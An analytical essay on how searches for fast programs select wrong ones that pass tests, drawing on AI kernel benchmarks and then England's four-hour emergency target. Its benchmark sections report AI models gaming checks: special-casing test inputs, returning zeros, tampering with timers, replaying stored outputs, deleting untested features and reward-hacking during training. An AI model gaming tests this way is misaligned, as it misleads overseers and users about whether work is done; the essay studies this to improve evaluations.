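She can't do this directly, because a correct program has to sort every file anyone might give it, and she can't try them all. What she has is an acceptance test, perhaps a hundred files with known answers. If A is the set of programs that pass it, her search will

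minimise C(x) over all x in A.

As long as every correct program passes, A contains all of F plus some wrong programs. Adding members to a set can't raise its minimum, so

lowest cost in A ≤ lowest cost in F.

Whenever the two differ, the cheapest program in A is a wrong one, and a perfect search will find it.

This matters mainly because wrong programs often skip work, which usually makes them faster than correct ones. They are therefore most common among the fastest programs, which the search is meant to find.

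Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, describe an AI-written GPU kernel that should add up 64 numbers. One of its loops stops a step early, so it adds only 32. The kernel then applies a function called GELU, which turns clearly negative numbers into values close to zero. On the benchmark's random inputs, even the half-sum is between about −10 and −4, so both the right and the wrong sum come out near zero. The half-sum would have to exceed about −2.7 for the error to be larger than the test's tolerance of 0.01. It never exceeded −3.7 in 400,000 sampled outputs, so running the same test many more times would probably not have caught the error.

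Some searches rely entirely on the acceptance test to judge correctness. Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, made random edits to compiled programs and kept the variants that used less energy. They assumed that any variant that passed the test suite still did everything it should. One of their programs was a financial model that ran so quickly that the benchmark repeated the whole calculation many times. The search found ways to skip the repeats, in one case by deleting a single subtraction instruction. The repeats are waste to someone who wants the model's results, but they are the needed work for someone using the program as a load to test a processor. The search could not distinguish these cases because the outputs were the same with or without the repeats.

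Another option is to penalise errors instead of rejecting every program that makes one. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, did this during part of their search for faster machine code. Their system, STOKE, adds a penalty for every wrong bit of output, which helps the search because a half-right program can be a step towards a correct one. But one of their problems was to round a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two contains a single 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong in each test. Over STOKE's usual 32 tests, that adds up to a penalty of 32, which a large enough reward for speed would outweigh.

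STOKE avoids this outcome by returning only programs with zero penalty, but on three problems of this kind it never built a correct program from scratch. Lin and colleagues grade correctness only as pass or fail in their GPU benchmark. A kernel that fails validation scores zero however fast it is, but an incorrect kernel that passes still gets full credit for its speed.

### The shadow price of a tolerance

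Programs that calculate with decimals have to round, so their testers accept any answer within some tolerance ε. Let C*(ε) be the lowest cost of a program whose error is at most ε. The shadow price of the tolerance is the rate at which this cost falls as the tolerance loosens:

shadow price = −dC*/dε.

For example, say a program improves its answer in passes, each of which takes 5 ms and cuts the error to a tenth. If we ignore the fact that passes come in whole numbers,

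C*(ε) = 5 · log₁₀(1/ε) ms, and the shadow price is about 2.2/ε.

A tolerance of 0.01 costs 10 ms. Loosening it to 0.011 saves about 0.2 ms, and loosening it to 0.1 saves 5 ms.

When the shadow price is positive, the lowest-cost program uses all the error it is allowed, including any margin a tester added out of caution. Lin and colleagues set many of their tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, finding the absolute tolerance it needs, and adding 25%. The margin keeps them from rejecting good kernels because of harmless rounding, but it also lets in kernels that are slightly less accurate than any reference run, and those may be faster.

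Their treatment of low-precision arithmetic shows how hard it is to separate exploits from legitimate optimisations. They list it as an exploit but allow it when the input and output formats match and the results meet tight tolerances, because some problems don't need full precision. That seems reasonable, since if a kernel meets the stated tolerance and its answers still aren't good enough, the tolerance was wrong.

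In *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*, Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues measured how much more energy programs can save when their output is allowed to be less accurate. Their search cut energy use by 14% on average when the output had to keep its original quality, and by 41% when it could contain errors that people found acceptable. For one scene in the graphics program Blender, the saving was 1% with an identical image and 10% with an image that looked acceptable. A physical meter measured the energy, but someone had to look at the image to decide whether the larger saving counted.

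### Solutions that sit exactly on the limit

If an optimal solution had room to spare on a constraint, the optimiser could often have used that room to cut the cost further. Optimal solutions therefore tend to meet their constraints with no margin, so a small mistake in a constraint can make them fail.

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, give an example from linear programming, where the cost and the constraints are weighted sums. The problem, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a total of at least 23.387405, and the solver's best solution gives exactly that total. Most of the weights are numbers like 84.644257, which probably describe a technical process or forecast, so nobody is likely to know them to more than three or four digits.

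If the weights are wrong by up to 0.1%, the total can fall short by as much as 450% of the required amount. This is because the total in this solution is one quantity of about 104,958 minus several others that add up to about 104,935. An error of 0.1% in the second figure is about 105, or four and a half times the remaining 23.4.

The worst case might never happen, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew random errors of up to 0.1%. The solution broke the constraint in half the trials, and in 18% of them it fell short by more than 150%. The average violation they give, 125%, must cover the failures alone, because counting the other trials as zero would bring it down to roughly 60%.

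*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examined 90 standard problems, of which PILOT4 was the worst. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% were enough to violate some constraint by more than 50%. The other 77 were less sensitive, so an optimum on the limit is not always this fragile.

Their remedy is to require each constraint to hold for every set of weights within the stated error, and then find the lowest-cost solution. With errors of 0.1%, this raised the cost by less than 1% in all 90 problems. The original PILOT4 solution therefore saved less than 1% of the cost, but small errors in the weights could make it violate a constraint by a huge amount.

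A tester can copy this by demanding more accuracy than she needs. But the method assumes that she has written down the right constraint and is unsure only of the numbers in it. A stricter tolerance would not have caught the kernel that added only half its numbers, because the kernel's largest error in the sampled outputs was 0.0005, a twentieth of what the test allowed.

### How soon a search finds a wrong winner

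Even a very good acceptance test can fail if the search is large enough. The numbers in this example are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them. Suppose 0.2% of the versions that a search generates are wrong, pass the test, and run faster than every correct version. The winner is then wrong if the search produces even one of them. With n independent versions, the chance of that is

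1 − 0.998ⁿ.

The last column shows what happens if the programmer improves her test so that it catches nine in ten of these versions, leaving 0.02%.

| Versions generated | Chance of a wrong winner | With the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 86% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With the better test, she can try exactly ten times as many versions at the same risk. To keep the risk at 5% with 10,000 versions, her test would have to catch about 99.7% of the wrong versions that now pass. Searches of that size are normal, since the method Dorn and colleagues developed typically evaluates tens of thousands of variants.

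Timing noise is a much smaller problem, because the error in the winner's measured time grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 increases that error by about half, but it raises the chance that the winner is incorrect from 18% to near certainty. Timing the winner again won't reveal that it is incorrect, because it really is fast.

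In real searches, new variants depend on earlier ones. Schulte and colleagues' search builds them mostly from the current leaders, so a wrong variant that passes the tests can become the parent of many more. To reduce the damage, they go back over the winner and remove every edit that has no measurable effect on energy use, which they found reduced problems with functions the tests didn't cover. This works for accidental damage, but an edit that saves energy by skipping untested work has a measurable effect, so it stays.

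### Which of the four variants is this?

This failure could arguably be called regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Under each label, the proxy is the cost of any program that passes the test, and the goal is the cost of a program that also works.

On the regressional reading, a wrong program's pass is an error in the proxy, and choosing the lowest cost selects for that error. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar situation in which a metric has several causes and the goal is related to only some of them. A program can pass because it is correct, or because its mistakes are in cases the tests don't cover. They count the result as a worse case of regressional Goodhart if the second cause behaves like ordinary noise, but here it doesn't. Garrabrant's advice for regressional failures was to keep choosing the best proxy value, which in the example means choosing a wrong program.

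The extremal reading fits better when the programmer chooses among finished versions, because the link between passing the test and being correct changes at a particular cost. Let c be the lowest cost of any correct program. Passing the test can be excellent evidence that a program works if its cost is above c, but every program that passes at a cost below c is wrong. This suggests examining a program more closely the further its cost falls below that of programs known to be correct.

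If the optimiser edits a program in response to test results, causal Goodhart is the better description. Editing the program to recognise the test files is metric manipulation, because it changes the test result without changing whether the program can sort.

The adversarial reading applies when the edit comes from a contractor who wants the fee. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The agent changes something that affects the metric but was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the metric. Here, none of the programmer's own versions recognised the test files, so she had no reason to guard against versions that did until she offered a fee. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as metric manipulation by an agent, so the mechanism is still causal.

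All these readings depend on A being larger than F.

### Proving that two programs agree

Sometimes the tester can close the gap by proving that a new program gives the same output as a trusted one for every possible input. Researchers have worked on this for decades in superoptimisation, the search for the fastest or shortest version of a piece of code.

The first superoptimiser, Henry Massalin's system of 1987, relied on tests. According to *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020), it tried combinations of instructions in order of length and stopped at the first that seemed to match the original under a fast probabilistic check. It therefore returned the shortest program in A, whether or not that program was in F.

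Schkufza and colleagues combined tests with proofs, mainly for speed. On their benchmarks they could attempt well under 100 proofs a second but run almost 500,000 test cases, enough to check about 15,000 candidates a second at 32 tests each. STOKE therefore tests each candidate first and attempts a proof only if it passes every test. When a proof fails, the theorem prover produces an input on which the candidate and the original program differ, and STOKE adds that input to its tests. It took only a few such failures to produce a reliable set of tests.

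Proof makes the example with 10,000 versions manageable. About 20 wrong versions would pass the original test and run faster than all the correct ones. The programmer can start with the fastest version and try to prove each one correct in turn, expecting to succeed at about the twenty-first. She may need fewer attempts, since one new test can eliminate several wrong versions. She can safely keep moving to the next version because a sound proof can't succeed by luck, whereas retiming runners-up until one did well meant selecting for luck again.

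A search that requires a proof of correctness can still find much faster programs. STOKE found a version of a cryptographic multiplication routine that ran 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's fully optimised output, and proved it equivalent to the original code. *Prism* (2026) goes further for GPU programs by checking each candidate's structure against algebraic rules before tuning its speed, so it compares running times only among verified candidates.

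Random tests can come close to a proof for some kinds of program. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, build on a method for checking whether two polynomials are the same. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, can agree on at most d values. If the tester picks a value at random from p possibilities, in a number system where arithmetic wraps round at a prime p, the chance that she misses the difference is at most d/p. With k independent tests it is at most

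(d/p)ᵏ.

With d = 10 and p = 1,009, one test misses a wrong polynomial less than 1% of the time, and three tests all miss it less than once in a million. Across 10,000 wrong candidates, the chance that any passes all three is then below 1%. Each further test keeps the chance below 1% for a search a hundred times larger, provided the tester draws values the search hasn't already adapted to. An ordinary test suite gives the programmer no such bound, because the same wrong program may keep passing no matter how many similar files she adds.

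Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a restricted class of programs, built from operations such as matrix multiplication, division and a limited use of exponentials. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) points out that matching results on random tests are not a mathematical proof. Its system relies mainly on formal rules, but someone has to write a new rule for each new operation. Random tests don't need these rules, but they ran too slowly on an ordinary processor to be the main check.

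Proof is also slow for large GPU programs. Biberstein and colleagues' system, DIRIGO, makes the problem smaller by checking whether two programs agree at one output position for every input. This works well for finding mistakes, since most of the mistakes they found this way affected every position they sampled. In the kernel that added half its numbers, for instance, any position can be wrong if the inputs are large enough.

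Proving a program correct requires checking every position. Of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed the usual tests, DIRIGO found 600 to be wrong and proved 1,646 correct. It ran out of time on 1,175 and couldn't handle another 1,872. For some of the kernels in which it found no mistake, a complete check would take an estimated seven years.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, which leaves some things out. DIRIGO treats a GPU's rounded numbers as exact, so it can't detect when a kernel's arithmetic is too imprecise to give good answers. A tester would still need numerical tests with a tolerance, and loosening that tolerance could allow a lower cost.

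STOKE's proofs cover only code without loops, and they assume that programs refer to one area of memory in a particular way. A proof might not hold for a program that breaks this assumption. STOKE also treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs. This simplification is safer because it can't make a wrong program pass, though it can make STOKE reject a correct program that replaces a multiplication with something equivalent.

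Two programs can also give the same outputs while using very different amounts of memory, so a proof of equivalence doesn't protect anything else the cost leaves out.

A proof that the new program matches the trusted one also doesn't show that the trusted one was right. If the programmer's original version drops any record with an accented name, a copy proved equivalent to it will drop the same records. For sorting, she could instead check directly that each output contains the same records as the input, in the right order, but few jobs have a requirement that can be stated so briefly and completely.

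A test of correctness can fail because the problem's definition is ambiguous. When Lin and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, they ran an AI optimiser on every candidate problem. In some cases it achieved large speedups by exploiting ambiguities in the definition, not by writing a kernel that did the intended computation faster. They removed those problems because a stricter check against the same definition would not have helped, since the definition also allowed the easier computation that the optimiser had found.

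## How often do cheap solutions pass the test without doing the work?

After removing the ambiguous problems, Lin and colleagues ran their AI optimiser on all 235 problems in the published benchmark. Several agents (AI systems that write, test and revise programs by themselves) worked on each problem under a fixed budget, and later agents could build on earlier agents' valid solutions. The researchers rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The last row of the table is the remainder, assuming they counted each submission only once.

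| Exploit | Submissions rejected | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision | 259 | Correctness |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 | Clock |
| Hiding work in another queue | 100 | Clock |
| Replaying stored outputs | 67 | Unclear |
| Other | 29 | Some of each |

Attacks on the clock make up at least 40% of the total. In those cases the program may do the whole job correctly, but the measured time is false. Another 44% use lower precision, which really does make the program faster but makes its answers less accurate than the task required. Lin and colleagues put lower precision in the same class as altering the timer, which seems odd, since a better clock would prevent only the timer attacks.

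Replaying stored outputs is hard to classify. The program computes the answer during the correctness check, stores it, and returns it during the timed runs. It seems better to call this an attack on correctness, because in real use the program would also return an old answer for new input, though one could also call it an attack on the clock, because the work happened before the timer started. Checking the output of every timed run, with new data each time, would expose it. Making the same check at the moment the timer stopped would also catch a lot of work hidden in other queues, because the answer wouldn't be ready yet. The two classes overlap wherever the tester checks one run and times another.

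The 14.5% doesn't measure how often a wrong program passes the test. A language model read every submission before it ran, so some of the rejected programs might have failed the ordinary checks anyway. The count also omits unnoticed exploits. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes later work on the same benchmark, assumes that a search strong enough to find fast kernels will also find gaps in any checker.

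### A program that returned its input

KernelBench-Verified gives better evidence of what passes a test. Zhang and colleagues had seven models each write five programs per KernelBench problem, without feedback, and counted the fastest correct one.

One problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test input was a 4,096 by 393,216 table of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged if it had exactly those dimensions, and ran a real ReLU kernel otherwise. On the test, the program appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

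Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the check on the dimensions is good evidence that GPT-5.5 fitted the program to the test. However, GPT-5.5 didn't have to search for the test data, because the standard prompt includes the code that generates it. A model might treat that code as part of the specification, but that is a weak justification here. ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so nobody would need it if the inputs were never negative.

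The researchers' remedy was to check each program on four versions of the input:

- the original numbers
- the numbers multiplied by 3, to expose errors that grow with large values
- the numbers multiplied by 0.01, to expose errors close to zero
- the numbers multiplied by −1, to expose programs that assume positive inputs.

A program had to pass all four versions, but only its time on the original counted. All four had the same dimensions. Writing a kernel for one size is ordinary practice, because a compiler can optimise a loop better when it knows the loop's length. Changing the size would also have missed the ReLU exploit, because that program works correctly at every size except the one in the test.

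The hidden versions alone affected 29 of the 250 problems, or 11.6%. Both the hidden versions and the correction to the slow baseline affected another six (2.4%). Of these 35 problems, 26 involved a single operation, like ReLU. A problem counts as affected if at least one of the seven models had a program that passed the old test and failed a new one, so 11.6% is not the share of programs that passed without doing the work.

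Some failures were honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares, which is well known to lose accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

On the single-operation problems (Level 1), the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. A few extreme programs can have a large effect on such an average. With about a hundred problems, one 374-fold speedup multiplies the geometric mean by

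374^(1/100) ≈ 1.06.

That one exploit explains more than a third of the fall, if a ReLU program without it would have run at PyTorch's speed. GPT-5.5's average over all three levels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 with both the hidden tests and a corrected baseline. Most of that drop came from correcting the baseline. Based on the figures for each level, the hidden tests alone would have lowered the overall average by less than a tenth.

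The four versions are also fairly easy to beat. The original ReLU inputs are all positive, so three versions contain only positive numbers and the fourth only negative ones. A program could pass every time by checking the first number, then returning the whole input if it is positive or a table of zeros if it is negative. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone could anticipate fixed changes like these, and suggest having a language model read each program and write inputs designed to break it. They also cite Zhu and others (2025), who used test cases written by a language model and found that KernelBench overstated correctness on Level 1 by 31%.

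Hidden test inputs can't expose a program that skips the work if its answers are always right. Three of KernelBench's Level 2 problems have zero as their answer for every input. In one of them, a step near the end turns every positive number into zero and the next step does the same to every negative number. GPT-5.5 detected that the answers were always zero and returned zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times. Zhang and colleagues dropped the three problems because they don't measure skill at writing kernels. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but returning zeros would serve a customer who only wanted the answers quickly very well.

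### The programs that survived

Zhang and colleagues then looked for hacks among programs that had passed all four versions and still beat the corrected baseline. They gave 453 of these to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which judged the code separately.

| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Neither judge flagged it | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
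| Both flagged it | 6 |

The researchers reviewed the last six by hand and judged four to be hacks (0.9% of the 453) and two to be legitimate, though parts of their appendix still count all six as hacks. The two they cleared had loops of a fixed length, 64 or 128 steps, which matched the sizes in the problem. Both would silently give wrong answers at larger sizes, so whether they are acceptable depends on whether the size will change.

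The count of four wrong programs is too low. According to the researchers, the eight that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly differed from PyTorch in special cases, such as how they treat NaN, the marker for a result that isn't a number. Adding the eight gives 12 programs, or 2.6%, and also adding the 34 gives 46, or 10%.

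One of the four confirmed hacks, however, looks legitimate. The task was to calculate running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. The running product of numbers between 0 and 1 soon becomes too small to store and is rounded to zero. GPT-5.5's program stopped there and left zeros in the rest of the row, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The program stops only if the product has reached zero, and zero times any finite number is zero, so Claude was wrong to object that it would give incorrect results for numbers of 1 or more. With larger numbers, it would run to the end of the row and lose its speed advantage. Infinities and NaNs could still change the result, but the researchers had excused other programs for much the same thing.

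They also claim that the products reach zero under all four versions of the input. That can't be right for the version with numbers between 0 and 3, because their running product tends to grow. Elsewhere they report dropping that version because PyTorch's own output was unusable.

Another of the four, written by the model Kimi K2.6, looks more like a mistake than an exploit. The program had to multiply each entry in a square table by a number belonging to the entry's column and then average a simple function of the results, but it used the number belonging to the row. With random data, this hardly changes the average over a billion entries. The typical error on the original inputs works out to about 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance. Using the right number would probably have been almost as fast.

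The other two gained little. One replaced a calculated length with a constant that is correct unless a group of data is empty. The second started a network from zeros instead of random values, which made it 2% faster and had almost no effect after 512 steps.

So about 2% to 10% of the audited programs were wrong for some input, depending on how much special cases matter. The audit also left out many programs. According to the appendix, the 453 audited programs came from five of the models, while the leaderboard implies that all seven had 767 programs faster than PyTorch.

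Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write the four hacked programs again. None of the hacks reappeared. This is encouraging, but the models might well have written something different on a second try even with the inputs still in the prompt. The acceptance test hadn't changed, so the old programs would still pass it.

### Real software and deleted features

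GSO is a benchmark that tests how well models can speed up open-source software. A patch succeeds if the software still passes its correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. GPT-5 also judged each patch several times, given the tests, the expert's version and written criteria, and the majority verdict was taken.

On average, 30% of attempts were hacks by this measure. Hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught only about two in five hacks. The models, which included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were all from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

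In one task, the software had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, because consecutive rows are much faster to fetch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checked only the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would treat them as consecutive and return rows 0 to 4. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never has the right numbers in all three positions.

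In another case, a Gemini model made a data-handling library faster by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file, a feature that none of the tests covered.

Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup cut hacks to between 1% and 5% of attempts. This is a little surprising, because programs that skip work ought to be most common among the fastest. GSO's developers think most of the hacks were crude tricks that didn't save much time. The models were also making individual attempts, and a search that kept the fastest of ten thousand patches might select hacks more often. When success is rare, hacks can make up a large share of the successes even if they are only a few per cent of attempts. Once the developers discounted hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth place on their leaderboard.

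Some of their verdicts are debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers in a table. There are 65,536 such numbers, so the table can hold the correct answer for each. The developers object that the patch replaced a public function, lost some of its normal behaviour and helped only the narrow case that some tests used. Those are real defects, but looking up answers is also a legitimate way to save time. The developers admit that what counts as a hack can be surprisingly unclear.

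### Right answers without a new kernel

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe hacks of another sort. They trained GPT-5 by rewarding it for correct and fast kernels, and saw six ways of avoiding the task:

- calling the ordinary library routine instead of writing a kernel
- calling the library and passing its result through a kernel that only copies it
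- adding zeros or multiplying by ones in a custom kernel
- running a custom kernel and ignoring its output
- putting the custom kernel behind a condition that is never met
- defining a kernel and never using it.

These programs can give perfectly correct answers, and most of them gain no speed. The reward explains why a model would learn to write them. A wrong program earned nothing, while a correct one earned

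σ(speedup − 0.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A program that matches the baseline's speed gets a reward of σ(0.2), or 0.55. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 43.7% of the evaluation problems, and its correct kernels averaged 0.73 times the baseline's speed, which gives a reward of 0.48. If the training problems were about as hard, an honest attempt earned roughly 0.437 × 0.48 = 0.21 on average. A library call running at half the baseline's speed would earn 0.43, about twice as much. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often each hack occurred.

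Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had already seen the same problem in smaller models, which often copied the reference program. They explain that when a model rarely writes a correct kernel, copies are almost the only programs that earn a reward, so training reinforces copying. A stronger model copied less, but sometimes rewrote only the easy steps and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators.

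In SOL-ExecBench, by contrast, the agents that produced the baselines could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they had to make the same library call that earned no credit in the other project. Someone who only wants a fast program has no reason to care who wrote the kernel. These hacks do defeat the aim of training or testing a model's skill, but running time was a poor proxy for that skill from the start.

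### What the checks miss

Hidden tests catch a faulty program only if whoever wrote them thought of the kind of input on which it fails. The results must also be kept from the model. Zhang and colleagues gave their models no feedback, and warn that a model told which hidden test it had failed could adjust to that test without fixing the fault.

Tightening the tolerance would have done nothing about the ReLU exploit, whose error on the original inputs was exactly zero. It can also reject honest programs. A GPU adds numbers in a different order from the reference, and the rounding error in a sum of N numbers grows roughly with √N. At a precision of about 10⁻⁷, a sum of a million numbers can be off by

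10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000 = 10⁻⁴.

When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct programs on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%. No program became faster, but the model's average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter test mostly rejected programs with large sums, which tended to be slow.

Some faults are in how the test runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes how the reference program can leave its answer in GPU memory. If a candidate then reserves the same memory without filling it, the old answer is still there, so the candidate passes. This could happen as easily by accident as by design. Keeping the reference answer in memory until the check is over prevents this, because the candidate has to use other memory.

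Fixed rules about code are easy to apply but narrow. Tehrani and colleagues trace which parts of a program refer to each other and reject the program if no custom kernel is within reach. This catches a kernel that is never called, but misses one that adds zeros or sits behind a condition that is never met, because the program still refers to it. They use a GPT-5 judge for those cases. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried compiled machine code as text, so reading the source alone is not enough to check them. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, leaves such files to manual review and also requires evidence that the submitted kernel ran on the chip.

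Model judges can detect things that no test input reveals, such as the deleted feature in GSO, but their errors are harder to determine. In the KernelBench-Verified audit, the two judges flagged 48 programs between them and agreed on only six. Counting only the programs that both judges flagged reduced false alarms but missed the eight programs with incorrect algebra. Reading all 48 by hand would have given a much better estimate. Asking one judge several times, as GSO's developers did, removes some of its random errors but not its consistent ones. Tehrani and colleagues face a similar problem because their judge is the model they were training, as it was before training, and may share the trained model's blind spots.

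Human reviewers make the final decision in most of these projects, but they see only a small share of the programs. Lin and colleagues review a program by hand when they propose to adopt it as a new baseline. This is sensible, because a baseline is the fastest program that passed every other check, so it is the most likely to have exploited a gap in those checks. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the running-product program suggests, and none of these projects reports how often.

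*SpecBench* (2026) labels a change as reward hacking if it improves a public score without improving a private one, which is based on more complex uses of the same program. This avoids judging the code or arguing about intent. But it doesn't distinguish cheating from the optimizer's curse, so it could label an innocent change as a hack when a lucky timing improves only the public score. The definition measures how far a gain carries over, which is probably what a customer cares about most.

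### How accurate is accurate enough?

Lower precision was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, even though Lin and colleagues allow some of it within tight tolerances. In their typical example, a program that should use 32-bit numbers calculates in FP16, a 16-bit format, and converts the result back.

Zhang and colleagues treat a very similar shortcut as normal practice. Their corrected baseline uses TF32 mode, which is faster because it rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. TF32 and FP16 both keep about three significant decimal digits. FP16 covers a smaller range, so very large results can overflow, but the two formats round ordinary inputs equally coarsely. The other benchmark therefore rejects programs for a degree of rounding that Zhang and colleagues include in their baseline.

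Both can be right, because they set different tasks. Either format stores 2,049 as 2,048, which hardly matters for one of a million brightness values in an image but does matter for an invoice in pounds.

A tester can measure a program's error as objectively as its running time. She can also measure the effect of that error on the finished application, for example by counting how many more questions a language model gets wrong with the faster kernel. Suppose it gets one more in a thousand wrong, and each reply costs 10% less. The owner of a chatbot that recommends films would probably accept that. A hospital using the same model to check drug doses might refuse, even if it agreed with all the measurements.

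## Which failures arise only when the number stands for a contested human value?

When a programmer times her program, she is measuring the cost she wants to reduce. A health service that limits waiting times also measures minutes, but it uses them to stand for good care, and people disagree about what good care is. Because both use the same unit, comparing them helps to separate failures that come from measuring time from failures that come from the goal.

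### Four hours in an emergency department

In 2004, the government required English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 it lowered the target to 95%. Hospitals took the target seriously because managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). Hospitals also faced fines. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, which was more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

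The fine was the same for a stay of 4 hours 10 minutes as for one of 10 hours, so hospitals had most to gain by hurrying patients who were close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues found a very large spike in departures at four hours. They also found that when some patients were about to exceed the limit, doctors gave less attention to some new arrivals.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells other examples from *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood's 2006 study of English health targets. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency department, or kept patients queuing in ambulances outside. According to official figures, 90% of patients were within the four-hour target, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some of those surveyed may have misremembered, or started counting earlier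 than the hospital did.

New Zealand set a six-hour target for emergency department stays in 2009. *New Zealand's emergency department target* compared the length of stay that four hospitals reported with the total length of stay, which included time in short-stay units. The reported length kept falling in 2011 and 2012, while the total stopped falling after 2010. Wales had a similar gap in its four-hour figures, because the clock could stop when active treatment ended, even if the patient was still in the department. Wales has now removed that exception. According to Nation.Cymru's *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row*, 61.1% of patients met the limit in October 2026, against a target of 95%, and that figure is not directly comparable with earlier months.

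None of these failures requires disagreement about good care. If a customer paid the programmer according to the share of files sorted within 100 ms, she could gain by abandoning every file that had already taken 101 ms. The short-stay units resemble her timer that stopped when the first core finished. This is metric manipulation, the form of causal Goodhart that affects any reading, and the usual checks still work. For example, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* looked at patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes. About 10% of those stays should be exactly 360 minutes, so a much higher share suggests that staff adjusted the times.

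### Were patients better off?

Gruber and colleagues had no data on waiting times from before the four-hour target. They used waits far from four hours to estimate what the distribution of waits near four hours would have looked like without the target. They treated patients who still stayed longer than four hours as a guide to what would have happened to the patients whom staff hurried through.

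The target cut the average stay by 21 minutes, or 8%, among patients whose stays it could plausibly affect. Admissions to the wards rose by about an eighth, but this led to no measurable increase in procedures or time spent on the wards, so many of the extra admissions were probably made just to stop the clock. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%, partly because more patients had died by then.

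Hospitals gamed the target, but it probably still saved lives. Deaths fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups with more extra admissions, which suggests that faster treatment was responsible. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers caution that this comparison between groups is not causal. The main estimate also depends on the hurried patients being similar to those who still waited. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but if anything that would make the estimated benefit too small.

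HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than 5 million patients in England that found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

The target also raised costs by about $129 per patient. Gruber and colleagues calculate a cost of $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasts one year and there are no later costs. That is good value by the typical American benchmark they cite, $100,000, but slightly too expensive by the British ones, which run from $28,000 to $42,000. Better data could change the $43,000 estimate, but it couldn't settle which benchmark to use.

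*Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* lists lost training opportunities and an adversarial culture between emergency departments and other specialties among the objections, and neither has a unit of measurement. Although a hospital can count deaths, people have to decide how much worse training they would accept to prevent one.

England still uses the standard. In 2011 the government made it one of several indicators on a dashboard, but hospitals still faced fines for missing it. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that hospitals had missed the 95% target nationally since July 2015. In 2019 a review proposed new measures, including the average wait, which would give no special reward for moving a patient out at 3 hours 59 minutes.

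NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) still leads with the number of patients dealt with within four hours. That number can hit a record while the share of patients dealt with in that time falls, if more people arrive. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reported a record 2.5 million attendances that October. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (2026) gives a less favourable assessment.

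### Optimising a model of human preference

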